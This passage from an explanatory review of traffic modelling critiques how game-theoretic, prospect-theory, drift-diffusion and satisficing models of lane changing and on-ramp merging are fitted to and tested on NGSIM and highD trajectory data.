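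Arbis and Dixit also let a₁ vary with the speed of the vehicle ahead relative to the lane changer, and b₁ with the follower's gap to that vehicle. This makes ten numbers to estimate.

### Solving and fitting by turns

The ten numbers determine how likely each driver is to choose each action. But in QRE each driver's probabilities also depend on the other's, so the researcher has to find the payoffs and solve the game together. Arbis and Dixit alternated between the two:

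1. Start with a guess that lane changers merge 40% of the time and followers give way 50% of the time.
2. Treat these as the drivers' beliefs, hold them fixed, and find the ten numbers that make the recorded choices most probable.
3. Put those numbers into the logit rule to get new probabilities of merging and giving way.
4. Use the new probabilities as beliefs and go back to step 2.

They ran ten rounds, by which time the beliefs matched the probabilities. The quantity that step 2 maximises is the log-likelihood,

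> sum over encounters of ln(probability of what the lane changer did) + ln(probability of what the follower did)

Taking logarithms turns a product of hundreds of small probabilities into a sum, which has its maximum at the same place.

Step 2 holds the beliefs fixed, so it ignores how changing one driver's payoffs also changes what the other driver should expect. The final parameter values are consistent with QRE, but other values might make the recording slightly more probable. If the equations have several solutions, the starting guess may also affect which one the procedure reaches.

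### Predicted and observed totals

To test the model, Arbis and Dixit split the encounters at random, fitted the numbers to 70% of them and made predictions for the remaining 119. They did this ten times. The averages were:

| Decisions per 119 encounters | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changer merges | 45.30 | 44.67 |
| Follower gives way | 23.00 | 25.44 |

The totals are close, but this is a weak test because it does not check which drivers merged. A model could predict the correct total of 45 merges but assign them all to the wrong drivers, so that its predictions were correct for only 29 of the 119 drivers.

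The test is also easy to pass, because each driver's payoffs include a constant that maximum likelihood adjusts until the predicted total equals the observed total in the fitting data. Test encounters drawn at random from the same 45 minutes will have nearly the same total. Even a model that did not use speeds or distances, and assigned every lane changer the average merging rate in the fitting data, would have predicted about 47 merges.

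Arbis and Dixit conclude that the model reproduces the variance of the decisions as well as the mean. But they calculate the standard deviation from the total, as √(Np(1 − p)), where N is the number of encounters and p is the share of drivers who chose the action, so the standard deviations must agree if the totals do.

Scoring each decision separately is more demanding. *A game theory based approach for modelling mandatory lane changing* (2019) scores its own models this way. It reports how many real lane changes they detected, how often they predicted a lane change that did not happen, and how large their errors were in the time and place of the change.

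### Did 54% of followers give way, or 19%?

Arbis and Dixit report that 53.9% of followers in the full sample gave way, but only 23 out of 119, or 19%, did so in the test sets. The test sets are random draws from the full sample, so each should contain about 64 followers who gave way, with a standard deviation of about five. A count of 23 would be nine standard deviations too low for a single draw, and it is an average over ten draws, so chance cannot explain the difference.

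The fitted parameters are consistent with the lower figure. When every traffic variable is at its sample average, they imply a 16% chance that the follower gives way. So the model was evidently fitted to labels in which about one follower in five gave way, and the 54% comes from somewhere else.

The 54% may come from a different threshold, one that counts any deceleration as giving way. The followers' accelerations had a mean of −0.13 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.88 m/s². If they followed a bell curve, about 56% would be below zero and about 45% below −0.25 m/s². But a different threshold does not account for the 19%, and Arbis and Dixit do not mention the discrepancy. If the model is used as background traffic, its followers would give way about one time in five, while the description of the sample suggests more than half the time.

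### A game with little interaction

The estimates show that lane changers prefer to merge late and followers prefer to give way early. Arbis and Dixit suggest that ramp drivers use the extra lane to get to the front of the queue.

The estimates also show how much each driver's choice depends on the other's, which is the reason for using a game. In average conditions, the lane changer hardly responds to the follower. Its fitted chance of merging is 43% if the follower is certain not to give way and 40% if the follower is certain to give way, although giving way should make merging more likely. This happens because the fitted payoff for merging is slightly above zero when the follower does not give way, while the payoff is zero when the follower does. The result is more sensible for a faster lane changer. At 45 km/h, with the vehicle ahead still at its average speed, the chance of merging is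 5% if the follower is certain not to give way and 40% if the follower is certain to give way.

(These calculations treat the payoffs as benefits. The printed logit formulas have minus signs, as if the payoffs were costs, but Arbis and Dixit interpret the estimates as benefits, and that reading comes closer to the recorded rates.)

The labels are a likely cause of the odd result. The test sets contained 45 merges on average but only 23 followers who gave way, so at least 22 lane changers merged in front of a follower labelled as not giving way. Many of these merges were probably harmless. When a car doing 31 km/h pulls in ahead of one doing 17 km/h, the follower may only need to hold its speed. The payoff table treats all of these merges as carrying a risk of collision, which would make drivers appear indifferent to that risk in the fitted model.

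The labels also omit a third option for the follower, moving to another lane. A follower who makes room this way without braking counts as not giving way. Arbis and Dixit considered adding the option but had too little data. Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*, note that few researchers have studied it and add it to a merging simulation.

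### Decisions that leave no trace

Recordings show when drivers change lane, but not when they decide against it. Arbis and Dixit therefore call the merging decision "latent" and treat each passing of a mainline vehicle as a moment of decision. This approach suits a ramp, where everyone has to merge. On an open motorway, a driver who stays behind a truck may have rejected a gap, failed to notice it, or never wanted to change lane.

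The analyst also has to decide how many decisions a driver has made. Suppose the driver follows the truck for 30 seconds, lets six gaps go by and takes the seventh. That is one lane change in seven decisions if each gap counts as a decision, or one in 31 if the driver is assumed to decide once a second. With λ set to 1, a logit model fitted to the first count puts the payoff of changing 1.8 units below that of staying, compared with 3.4 units for the second. A simulation can use either estimate, as long as its drivers decide as often as the analyst assumed. If a model fitted to gaps runs once a second, its drivers will change lane far too often.

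*Traffic programming*, a doctoral thesis on aggressive lane changing, divides driving into two phases, "Stay" and "Execution", and fits its model to the recorded behaviour in each. The fitting procedure therefore has examples of drivers not changing lane as well as examples of them changing. Some of the difficulty remains, because the analyst still chooses where one phase ends and the next begins.

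### Noise in the recordings

The label for giving way depends on acceleration, which the NGSIM cameras did not measure. They recorded positions, ten times a second, and a program calculated speeds and accelerations from the differences. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, show how much this magnifies errors. If the errors in position are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the error in acceleration has a standard deviation of

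> √6 × σ / (time step)²

With a time step of 0.1 seconds, a one-centimetre error in position becomes an error of 2.4 m/s² in acceleration, almost ten times the threshold for giving way. In the published files for Interstate 80 and US Highway 101, about 10% of accelerations were beyond ±3 m/s², and recorded speeds tended to jump between certain values, as if drivers used the pedals only in short, hard bursts.

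Thiemann and colleagues reduced the noise by replacing each value with a weighted average of the values around it, with weights that fall exponentially with distance in time from the value being replaced. They used smoothing times of 0.5 seconds for positions, 1 second for speeds and 4 seconds for accelerations, but acknowledged that there is no general rule for choosing them. Arbis and Dixit used the same values.

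A smoothing time of four seconds is long compared with the behaviour being labelled. Suppose a follower brakes at 1 m/s² for two seconds, exactly as the ramp vehicle passes, and otherwise holds a steady speed. It has slowed by 7 km/h to let the other car in. But only about 23% of the weight in the average falls within those two seconds, so the smoothed acceleration is −0.23 m/s². This is just above the threshold, so the follower is labelled as not giving way. Conversely, hard braking a few seconds earlier for some other reason can make a follower appear to give way. Less smoothing would make the timing more precise but leave more noise in the data.

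Smoothing cannot remove errors that recur in the same place. The Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006) described the NGSIM recordings as the most detailed and accurate of their kind, and they became the standard source for such research. *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* (Coifman and Li, 2017) noted that a growing minority of researchers had found unrealistic relationships in the recordings.

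In *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras*, Coifman and Li (2024) went back to the first 15 minutes of the Interstate 80 video and tracked the vehicles again by hand. Most of the seven cameras' views overlapped slightly, but the NGSIM team had assumed that each view began exactly where the previous one ended. The program therefore counted each overlapping stretch of road twice, and vehicles seemed to surge forward as they passed from one camera to the next.

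These false surges affect every vehicle at the same points on the road, so collecting data on more vehicles does not average them out. A follower near one of the six boundaries may therefore get the wrong label. The new data remove the surges and contain 23% more vehicles, but keep the original lane-change times. Coifman and Li also found that vehicles sometimes travel side by side within the wide lane where the ramp joins, which makes it unclear who has merged in front of whom.

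### Why λ and the payoffs cannot be told apart

Better recordings would help with labels and noise. They would not help with a third difficulty, which comes from the mathematics of the model.

In the logit rule, the chance of changing lane is σ(λ(C − S)), where C and S are the expected payoffs of changing and staying. Suppose a researcher doubles every payoff in the lane changer's half of the table. Because C and S are averages of those payoffs, weighted by the chance that the follower yields, they double as well. If the researcher also halves λ, then

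> (λ/2) × (2C − 2S) = λ(C − S)

and the chance of changing lane stays exactly the same, whatever the lane changer believes about the follower. The same holds for the follower's payoffs and λ.

Recorded traffic cannot determine λ and the payoffs separately, because only their product affects the predictions. In the worked example, λ was 1 and the lane changer's payoffs were 2 and −4 for changing and 0 for staying. Doubling both drivers' payoffs and halving λ to 0.5 leaves the equations p = σ(6q − 4) and q = σ(3p − 1) unchanged, so the solution is still p = 0.13 and q = 0.35. The two versions make every possible recording equally probable, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The researcher has to fix either λ or the payoffs by convention and can then estimate the other.

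Arbis and Dixit leave λ out of their formulas, which amounts to setting it to 1. Each of their coefficients therefore combines how much drivers care about something with how consistently they act on it. For example, each additional metre of remaining ramp lane adds 0.043 to the lane changer's payoff for not merging. If the same model fitted to another ramp gave coefficients half as large, the recordings could not show whether the drivers there cared half as much about everything or chose more erratically.

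Ratios of payoff coefficients do not depend on the value the researcher gives λ, because λ cancels out. For example, dividing a₀ by a₂ shows that a lane changer with about 35 metres of ramp left is equally inclined to wait or to merge in front of a follower who gives way.

Differences in λ can also be meaningful. If a researcher assumes that two groups of drivers have identical payoffs, a higher fitted λ for one group indicates more consistent choices. Any comparison of λ between encounters with automated cars and encounters with human-driven cars needs this assumption. The assumption is strong, because people might well mind a collision with an automated car more or less than one with a human-driven car.

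Adding psychological detail to a model makes its parameters harder to estimate. Wang, Wang and He (2026) include drivers' appetite for risk in a game model of merging. An analyst who sees only the accepted gaps would have to separate this quantity from λ as well.

### Fitting a repeated game

Kyungwon Kang and Hesham Rakha use a different procedure in *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*. Their model also concerns merging but uses Nash equilibrium instead of QRE. The lane changer can merge, wait for the follower to pass, or speed up and merge further ahead. The follower can yield or block.

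The game is "repeated" because drivers keep reconsidering as they travel along the ramp. At each step, the model adds the current payoffs to those from earlier steps, and a factor δ sets how much weight each step gets. With δ = 1.4, each step counts 1.4 times as much as the one before. This is meant to stop simulated drivers from switching back and forth when two options are almost equally good.

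Kang and Rakha took 1,504 observations from the NGSIM recording of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles. They labelled the lane changer's action by the gap it chose, and the follower's by the spacing between the two vehicles. They then reviewed all the labels and changed those that did not seem to reflect the drivers' intentions. Such a review can correct obvious mistakes, but it can also artificially raise the model's score if the reviewers' idea of sensible driving matches the model's assumptions.

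Maximum likelihood does not suit a Nash model. When the equilibrium consists of one definite action for each driver, every other action has a probability of zero, so a single driver who does something else reduces the likelihood of the whole recording to zero. QRE avoids this because it gives every action some probability. Instead of maximising likelihood, Kang and Rakha minimise the sum of 1 − pq over all observations, where p and q are the probabilities that the model gives to the two recorded actions. An observation that the model considers impossible then adds only 1 to the sum. A program searches for the payoff values that give the smallest sum, and it must solve the game for every observation each time it tries new values.

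Kang and Rakha fitted the model to 685 observations from the first half hour and tested it on 819 from the next 15 minutes. This is a better test than a random split because nearly all the test drivers are new, although the road and the morning are the same. With δ = 1.4, the best of the six values they tried, the repeated game predicted 86.9% of the test observations correctly. A version in which drivers consider only the current moment predicted 88.0% correctly. Kang and Rakha acknowledge that the recordings show no benefit from repetition, partly because some combinations of actions are rare in the data, and use simulation to argue for the repeated game.

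The fitted parameters are much less stable than the model's scores. When a lane changer merges in front of a follower who yields, the lane changer's payoff depends on safety and on how little ramp is left. Raising δ from 1.2 to 1.4 changed the fitted weight on safety from 9.2 to 27.3 and the weight on the ramp term from 5.2 to 97.1. The model scored between 86% and 87% in both cases.

Some of this is again due to scale, since multiplying all of a driver's payoffs by the same positive number leaves a Nash equilibrium unchanged. But the ratio between the two weights also changed, from about 0.6 to 3.6, which scale cannot explain. With 26 payoff numbers to estimate, very different sets can predict about equally well, so it would be a mistake to treat any one set as a measurement of what drivers care about.

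### Letting λ vary with distance

Lian and colleagues fit the payoff weights and λ in their model of left turns across oncoming traffic using 132 minutes of drone video from two signal-controlled junctions in Florida. The turning driver chooses among three accelerations and the oncoming driver among five, which makes 15 combinations.

Each driver's payoff is a weighted sum of safety, speed of progress and right of way. Lian and colleagues rescale the payoff values to lie between 0 and 1, and make the three weights sum to 1 for every combination of actions. These conventions fix the scale of the payoffs, which lets the researchers estimate λ.

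The fitting procedure, described in the paper as expectation maximisation, resembles the alternating method used by Arbis and Dixit. It starts with every action equally likely and λ at 2. A small neural network adjusts the weights and λ to make the recorded actions more probable, and the program then recalculates the choice probabilities. These two steps repeat until the probabilities change by less than 0.01, which took 15 rounds.

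Lian and colleagues' main novelty is to estimate a separate λ for each distance from the point where the two paths cross. For oncoming drivers, λ rises as they approach that point. For turning drivers, it peaks about 12 metres away and then falls. Lian and colleagues interpret this as drivers' rationality changing with their sense of danger.

The pattern may instead come from the payoff formula, which measures safety in seconds and gives a second the same value at every distance. If a second matters more to drivers close to the crossing point, the fitted λ will rise to compensate. The rise in λ during a lane change in the model of Wang, Li and colleagues may likewise come from the payoff formula. Separating the two explanations would require independent evidence of how the payoffs change with distance.

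The model predicted 78.8% of turning drivers' actions and 78.5% of oncoming drivers' actions in the test data. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Lian and colleagues trained the neural network in many passes and kept the version that was most accurate on the same test data. The sample is also small for a model with 45 payoff weights per driver. It has 819 video frames, and frames from the same encounter look much alike.

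When the fitted model controls simulated cars, most of the randomness disappears. Lian and colleagues blend the most likely acceleration with the average of all the possible ones, rather than drawing an action at random from the fitted probabilities. Far from the crossing point, the average dominates. In one of their examples, an oncoming driver 34 metres away has a 29% chance of braking at 2 m/s² and a 34% chance of accelerating, but the simulated car instead brakes gently at about 0.35 m/s². This makes the driving smooth but removes the occasional bad choice that a QRE model is meant to reproduce.

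## What limits a driver besides noisy choice?

In a QRE model, drivers have correct expectations of each other and go wrong only when they choose. Other models put the limit elsewhere. Drivers may overweight a small risk, fail to watch the follower, need time to make up their minds, or keep to a plan until it stops being good enough. (Level-k models instead limit how many steps drivers take in reasoning about each other.)

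The difference matters in testing because each limit causes different mistakes. A driver who chooses erratically may pull out in front of a car they have seen, while an inattentive driver pulls out because they have not seen it. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) write that it is hard for rule-based models such as MOBIL to reproduce how widely individual drivers vary. These limits are competing explanations of that variation.

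### Overweighting a small risk

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles, and revised it in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory. In this theory, people judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually their present situation. The 1992 version gives a gain or loss of size x the value

> x^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss

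The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. The exponent makes each further unit matter slightly less than the one before.

People also replace the probability p of an outcome with a decision weight,

> w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. These numbers describe the typical participant in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. A 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of 4%, and a 60% chance gets a weight of 52%, so people overweight rare losses and underweight likely ones.

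Suppose the lane changer values getting past the truck at 2, staying behind it at 0 and a collision at −100, and that pulling out carries a 1% chance of a collision. These numbers are invented, and the real chance is far smaller.

| How the driver evaluates pulling out | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities and payoffs | +0.98 | changes |
| Value function only | +0.53 | changes |
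| Probability weighting only | −2.1 | stays |
| Both | −3.5 | stays |

In this example, loss aversion alone does not deter the driver, but overweighting the 1% chance does.

The result also depends on the reference point. A driver who expected to drive at 120 km/h may experience staying behind the truck as a loss of 2. Staying is still better for that driver, but its advantage shrinks from 3.5 to 1.1. Modellers have to decide which reference point drivers use, because a recording does not show it.

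It is uncertain how well these formulas apply to driving, because the participants in the experiments knew the probabilities, while drivers don't know their chance of a collision. After thousands of uneventful lane changes, a driver may treat that chance as zero instead of overweighting it.

Several researchers have fitted prospect theory to traffic. *From Behavioral Psychology to Acceleration Modeling* (Hamdar and Mahmassani, 2014) uses the theory's value function in a car-following model calibrated on NGSIM recordings. In *Research on Decision-Making Behavior of Discretionary Lane-Changing Based on Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Xue-qin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) calibrated a model of discretionary lane changes on data from an urban expressway. They report that it described drivers more accurately than a random-utility model, the family that includes logit, and attribute this to drivers'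 aversion to risk.

Prospect theory can also be combined with noisy choice. In *Optimization of Lane-Changing Decision Model for Enhancing Human Factors*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2023) use prospect theory to calculate the value of a discretionary lane change, then a logit rule to turn that value into a probability. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2019) reports that, for cars merging at roundabouts, a prospect-theory model beat a rule based on time to collision and matched a neural network while using much less training data.

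A better fit does not show that drivers distort probabilities, though, because prospect theory also adds adjustable parameters. The game of Wang, Wang and He (2026), in *Risk appetite-enhanced game-theoretic approach for modelling mandatory lane-changing behaviour*, illustrates the problem. It covers on-ramp merges, and each driver's payoff sets time saved against danger:

> payoff = W × G^α − (1 − W) × k × D^α

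Here G is the gain in efficiency, D is the loss of safety, k is the degree of loss aversion and W is the weight the driver gives to gains. W comes from a weighting function that distorts the relative importance of time and safety, not the chance of a collision, so the model does not overweight small risks in the way the example does.

The weighting function also cancels the loss aversion. It sets

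> W / (1 − W) = k × (γ / (1 − γ))^α

where γ is the true importance of efficiency. If time and safety are equally important and k is 2, gains get a weight of 2/3 and losses a weight of 1/3, which exactly offsets the doubling of losses. In general, substituting the second formula into the first gives

> payoff = (1 − W) × k × [(γG / (1 − γ))^α − D^α]

Loss aversion now affects only the factor in front of the brackets. If a driver's k, α and γ are the same for every option, that factor multiplies all of the driver's payoffs equally, so the Nash equilibrium does not change.

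Wang, Wang and He report that their model detected about 92% of the merging decisions in each of two NGSIM recordings. They attribute its advantage over earlier games to loss aversion, but under their own formulas it must come from something else, such as the exponent α or the way they measure time and danger.

### Aggression and inattention

*A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (Yoo and Langari, 2020) models the lane change as a Stackelberg game with the lane changer as leader. The lane changer predicts how the vehicles behind in the neighbouring lanes would respond to each possible move, and picks the move with the best result, without any random choice.

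Each driver has an index q, which runs from 0 for a fully cautious and attentive driver to 1 for a fully aggressive or inattentive one. The value of moving to another lane is

> clear distance ahead + (gap to follower − closing speed × T − distance needed to change lane)

where T is how far ahead the driver predicts, and falls as q rises. Suppose the follower is 60 metres back and closing at 6 m/s. A cautious driver who predicts eight seconds ahead subtracts 48 metres from the gap, and a careless one who predicts two seconds ahead subtracts 12. (Both times are illustrative.) The careless driver therefore finds the same gap much more attractive.

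The index also delays when a driver notices another car entering the lane. An attentive driver notices the car when its nearest front corner crosses a set line, while an inattentive driver notices it only when roughly the middle of the car crosses that line.

In Yoo and Langari's model, drivers do not know each other's payoffs, so a lane changer can expect a follower to yield when the follower does not intend to. Yoo and Langari acknowledge that this departs from the standard Stackelberg equilibrium and that they have not worked out its theory. But it lets the model include mistakes caused by wrong expectations, which QRE does not.

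In two-vehicle tests, two cautious drivers never changed lanes, and two aggressive drivers came closest to colliding. When an aggressive driver met a cautious one, the danger stayed fairly low. Yoo and Langari then simulated traffic on 200 metres of three-lane highway and compared it with the 100-Car study, which recorded American drivers over two million miles.

| | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
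|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car study | 82 | 761 | 9 |
| Simulation, attentive drivers | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Simulation, inattentive drivers (q = 0.75) | 2 | 26 | 13 |

The proportions are similar, but the comparison is weak. The two simulated crash counts are one and two, so a single extra crash would change the ratios a great deal. The near-crash count depends on a cut-off that the researchers chose. If their formula measures distance in metres, one car directly behind another counts as a near-crash only within about 0.7 metres. A looser cut-off would give more near-crashes and a different ratio. The rise in danger with inattention is also expected, because the model is designed so that a higher q makes drivers leave smaller margins. Yoo and Langari call the comparison qualitative and do not present it as a true validation.

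The model's main weakness as an account of human limits is that it uses a single index for both aggression and inattention. Yoo and Langari accept that the two differ, but argue that they can look alike, as when either kind of driver moves into a gap that is too small. They would look different in other situations. A horn might stop a driver who had not noticed the follower, but it would give an aggressive driver no new information. The index is also a lasting trait, so the model leaves out brief lapses, such as when an otherwise careful driver looks away from the mirror for two seconds.

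### Deciding takes time

Logit and prospect-theory models predict what a driver chooses but not how long the choice takes. Drift-diffusion models predict both. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced them in 1978 in a theory of memory. Applied to a lane change, they assume that the driver gathers evidence from moment to moment:

> new evidence = old evidence + drift × time step + random noise

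The drift is positive when traffic conditions favour changing lane and negative when they do not. The driver changes lane once the evidence reaches a threshold. A high threshold makes hasty mistakes rarer, but the gap may close before the evidence reaches that threshold.

These models also have to account for response times. *Are you sure?* (2024) found that drivers turning left across oncoming traffic took longer to decide when the oncoming car was further away, in time or in distance. The study's drift-diffusion model reproduces this by lowering the evidence threshold as the gap shrinks, so drivers under pressure decide on less evidence.

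*A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2023) extends such a model to overtaking on a road with oncoming traffic. In the extended model, the driver's initial speed affects the drift, the threshold and the initial bias.

The first of these models fitted to ordinary lane changes covers cars stuck behind trucks, as in the worked example. Li, Mahmassani and colleagues (2025), in *Using Drift Diffusion Model to Analyze Cars' Lane Change Decisions*, used almost two hours of helicopter video of Interstate 395 near Washington, DC. They found 284 cases of a car following a truck for at least five seconds, and the car changed lane in only 41 of them. They then removed 16 cars whose drivers seemed content to follow, because a model of decision timing should include only drivers who are making a decision.

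In the fitted model, the evidence starts at 10, minus 0.33 for each second of headway to the truck, and the threshold is 20. The drift per second is

> −0.23 + 0.18 × arctan(g − 16.7) + 0.10 × arctan(u) + 0.74 if the gap in the next lane is growing

Here g is the distance to the follower in metres, and u is how much faster the next lane is moving than the truck, in m/s. The arctan function levels off quickly, so a 20-metre gap encourages a lane change about 80% as much as a 60-metre gap. A gap below 16.7 metres discourages a lane change.

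Whether the gap is growing matters much more. Suppose the driver is 1.9 seconds behind the truck, the next lane is 6 m/s faster and the follower stays 60 metres back. The formula gives the driver about a 35% chance of changing lane within 20 seconds if the gap between the follower and the vehicle ahead of it stays the same, and about an 89% chance if that gap grows throughout.

The noise is large compared with the drift. With a steady gap, ten seconds of drift adds 1.9 to the evidence, while the noise over the same period has a standard deviation of 6.1. Li and colleagues suggest that part of the noise comes from differences between drivers, because they fitted one set of parameters to everyone.

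The formula also leaves out some obvious dangers. It includes the distance to the follower but not the follower's speed. *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025) likewise calculates drift from distances and the driver's own initial speed. Li and colleagues dropped the gap to the vehicle ahead in the next lane because it had no significant effect. They acknowledge that their model can therefore predict a lane change when there is no room for one.

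### Keeping to a plan until it feels too risky

A driver in a drift-diffusion model keeps weighing the evidence until they reach a decision. Simon's idea of satisficing suggests that drivers do less than that. *A Bounded Rational Driver Model*, an early application of this idea to car following, assumes that a driver keeps the same acceleration until the situation differs from what they want by more than they are willing to ignore, and then works out a new one.

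Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, developed this idea into a model of two drivers who influence each other. They object that game-theoretic models leave out communication and usually offer only a few actions, such as "yield" or "merge". In their Communication-Enabled Interaction (CEI) framework, each driver has a plan, watches the other car to form a belief about where it is going, and uses that belief to judge the plan's risk. The driver replans only when the risk passes a personal threshold.

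Siebinga and colleagues first applied the framework to two cars on merging roads, with no steering. De Roodt extended it to discretionary lane changes with steering, several lanes and up to four vehicles. Every vehicle in the simulation follows the same steps.

For the eight-second plan, the driver chooses the accelerations and steering angles that minimise

> 0.4 × (speed error)² + 10 × (sideways speed error)² + 1000 × (heading error)² + 1000 × (steering angle)² + 5 × (acceleration)²

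added up over the points of the plan, where each "error" is the difference from what the driver wants. Driving 6 m/s slower than desired costs 14.4 at each point, and accelerating at 1 m/s² costs 5. The formula contains no cost for being close to another car, because risk enters separately, as a limit on which plans the driver will accept. De Roodt set the five weights by hand, and they largely determine whether a driver deals with a slow truck by braking or by changing lane.

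Communication here means movement, because the drivers ignore indicators. The delay and error in their perception of speed take the form

> change in perceived speed = update rate × (true speed − perceived speed) + noise

The driver uses the other car's movement to form a belief about where that car will be at each moment of the plan. This belief is a bell-shaped distribution centred on the position the car would reach if it kept moving as it is now. It widens with the square of the time ahead, because a small unexpected acceleration changes the car's position far more after eight seconds than after one.

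Perceived risk is mainly the probability, under this belief, that the two cars will be in the same place at the same time. De Roodt adds smaller terms for leaving the road and for straying towards the next lane.

As a simplified example, suppose the lane changer plans to move left and continue at 24 m/s, and the follower's centre is 60 metres behind its own. Both cars are 4.5 metres long, and the standard deviation of the belief is t²/6 metres after t seconds, a value Siebinga and colleagues use when updating beliefs. The highest risk at any point in the plan is 0.18 if the lane changer thinks the follower is doing 30 m/s, and 0.47 if it thinks the follower is doing 33 m/s.

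Each driver's upper threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.5, so a risk of 0.18 is too low to cross it, while 0.47 makes most drivers replan. The new plan must bring the risk well below the threshold, which gives the driver some time before the next replan. A lower threshold, between 0.2 and 0.3, keeps drivers from staying too cautious. If the risk stays below it for three seconds, the driver replans and can speed up again. Between replans, the driver does not look for a better plan, even if one exists.

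If risk were the only trigger, drivers would wait until they were close behind the truck, so De Roodt added a second trigger, a small drift-diffusion model. Evidence for moving builds up while the left lane is faster than the current one by more than a threshold, which varies between drivers from 3 to 4 m/s. The complete model combines satisficing, gradual accumulation of evidence and misperceived speed.

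### Evidence from the merging experiment

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, tested the idea on nine pairs of people in a top-down driving simulator. In each of 990 trials, the two cars were on course to collide where their roads joined, and the drivers could only accelerate or brake. People tended to hold one acceleration for a while and then switch to another, as drivers who replan only occasionally would. The model produced the same pattern with risk thresholds fitted to each person. It crashed in 29 trials and the humans in 28, although the researchers left crashes out of their other comparisons.

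Safe distances also emerge without a rule for keeping them. In the 2023 simulations, a following car settled at a gap that grew in proportion to speed, as it does for real drivers, but the gaps were shorter than the roughly 12 to 23 metres they keep at those speeds.

The thresholds are hard to interpret because a small change in one can reverse which driver goes first. Siebinga and colleagues expected a driver with a low risk threshold to brake early and let the other go first, and this happened in one simulation. When they slightly raised this driver's lower threshold, the same cautious driver accelerated hard and went first, because their model does not treat high speed as risky. A researcher who observes only who went first therefore cannot reliably infer the thresholds.

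### Testing the lane-change model on German motorways

De Roodt compared the lane-change model with highD recordings of two kinds of scene. In both, a car approaches a slower vehicle while another car comes up in the left lane. The speed difference between the first car and the slower vehicle is large in one scene and small in the other. De Roodt used a similarity measure to select the 300 recorded cases closest to each scene, then simulated each case ten times from its recorded starting positions and speeds.

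| | Large speed difference | Small speed difference |
|---|---|---|
| Real drivers who changed lane | 36.0% | 15.0% |
| Simulated drivers who changed lane | 36.2% | 22.4% |
| The same, without the speed-gain trigger | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| Simulated decisions that matched the real driver's | 85% | 88% |
| Matches if the model always predicted "stays" | 64% | 85% |

The model does well when the speed difference is large. When the difference is small, the model changes lanes one and a half times as often as real drivers do, and it is only about three percentage points better than always predicting that the driver stays in lane. In 44% of the model's lane changes in those scenes, the real driver stayed in lane.

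The speed-gain trigger makes the model match the number of lane changes people make in the first scene but exceed it in the second. Without the trigger, the model changes lane too rarely in the first scene and about as often as people do in the second. So the drift-diffusion and satisficing parts of the model both determine how well the totals match.

The simulation may also match individual drivers' decisions less well than it appears to. De Roodt sets each simulated driver's desired speed to the highest speed that the real driver reached in the recording. A driver who moved left and sped up therefore gets a higher desired speed than one who stayed behind the truck, so the simulation's input already partly reflects the real driver's decision. Estimating desired speed only from the period before the decision would avoid this problem.

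The clearest failure is that simulated followers react too late. Real followers began to slow down as soon as the lane changer started to move across, while simulated followers hardly reacted until it had almost crossed the line. They extrapolate the lane changer's current movement and do not infer what it intends to do, so they barely respond to a slight drift to the left. An automated vehicle changing lanes among such followers would get less cooperation than on a real road.

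Simulated drivers also slowed too abruptly behind the truck and then hung back for too long, while real drivers made smaller and more frequent corrections. This suggests that people on a motorway reconsider more often than the model's thresholds allow, which counts against its strict form of satisficing.

In the 6,000 simulations, no vehicles collided and six left the road. In one of the ten simulation rounds, three drivers began a lane change and returned to their original lane when the approaching follower made the risk too high. De Roodt points out that real drivers often abandon lane changes and that existing lane-change decision models do not represent this. For example, a QRE model with only one decision point cannot reverse a lane change once it has begun.

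### When the follower arrives faster than expected

The accounts differ most clearly when something changes partway through the lane change. Suppose the lane changer judges that the follower, 60 metres back, is travelling at 30 m/s when its actual speed is 33 m/s.

| Account | What the lane changer does |
|---|---|
| Noisy choice (QRE) | Becomes less likely to pull out once the payoffs reflect the true speed, but sometimes does so anyway |
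| Prospect theory | Was already wary of a small risk, and becomes only somewhat warier as it grows |
| Inattention | Carries on as before until it notices |
| Aggression | Notices, but gives the extra speed little weight |
| Drift-diffusion | Responds gradually, and may still go if it had nearly decided |
| Satisficing | Keeps to its plan until the risk passes its threshold, then brakes, waits or turns back |

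The entry for prospect theory follows from the weighting formula. If the follower's extra speed raises the chance of a collision from 1% to 5%, the driver's decision weight rises only from 4% to 11%, so the driver treats a fivefold increase in danger as less than threefold. The entry for drift-diffusion describes the general mechanism, but in the fitted model of Li and colleagues, a faster follower affects the decision only by shrinking the gap.

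De Roodt ran similar cases with the satisficing model. The lane changer was travelling at 30 m/s and the follower at 32 m/s. When the follower started 50 metres back, the lane changer pulled out without speeding up, and the follower had to brake. When the follower started 20 metres back, the lane changer slowed down, let it pass and moved in behind it.

Recordings of accepted gaps cannot separate these accounts, because each has a parameter that makes drivers bolder. A driver who takes a tight gap may have little loss aversion, a high q, a low evidence threshold or a high risk threshold. The highD recordings follow each car for only about 420 metres, and each driver appears only once in de Roodt's samples, so a consistently bold driver looks the same as an ordinary driver behaving erratically for a moment. The recordings also don't show where drivers were looking.

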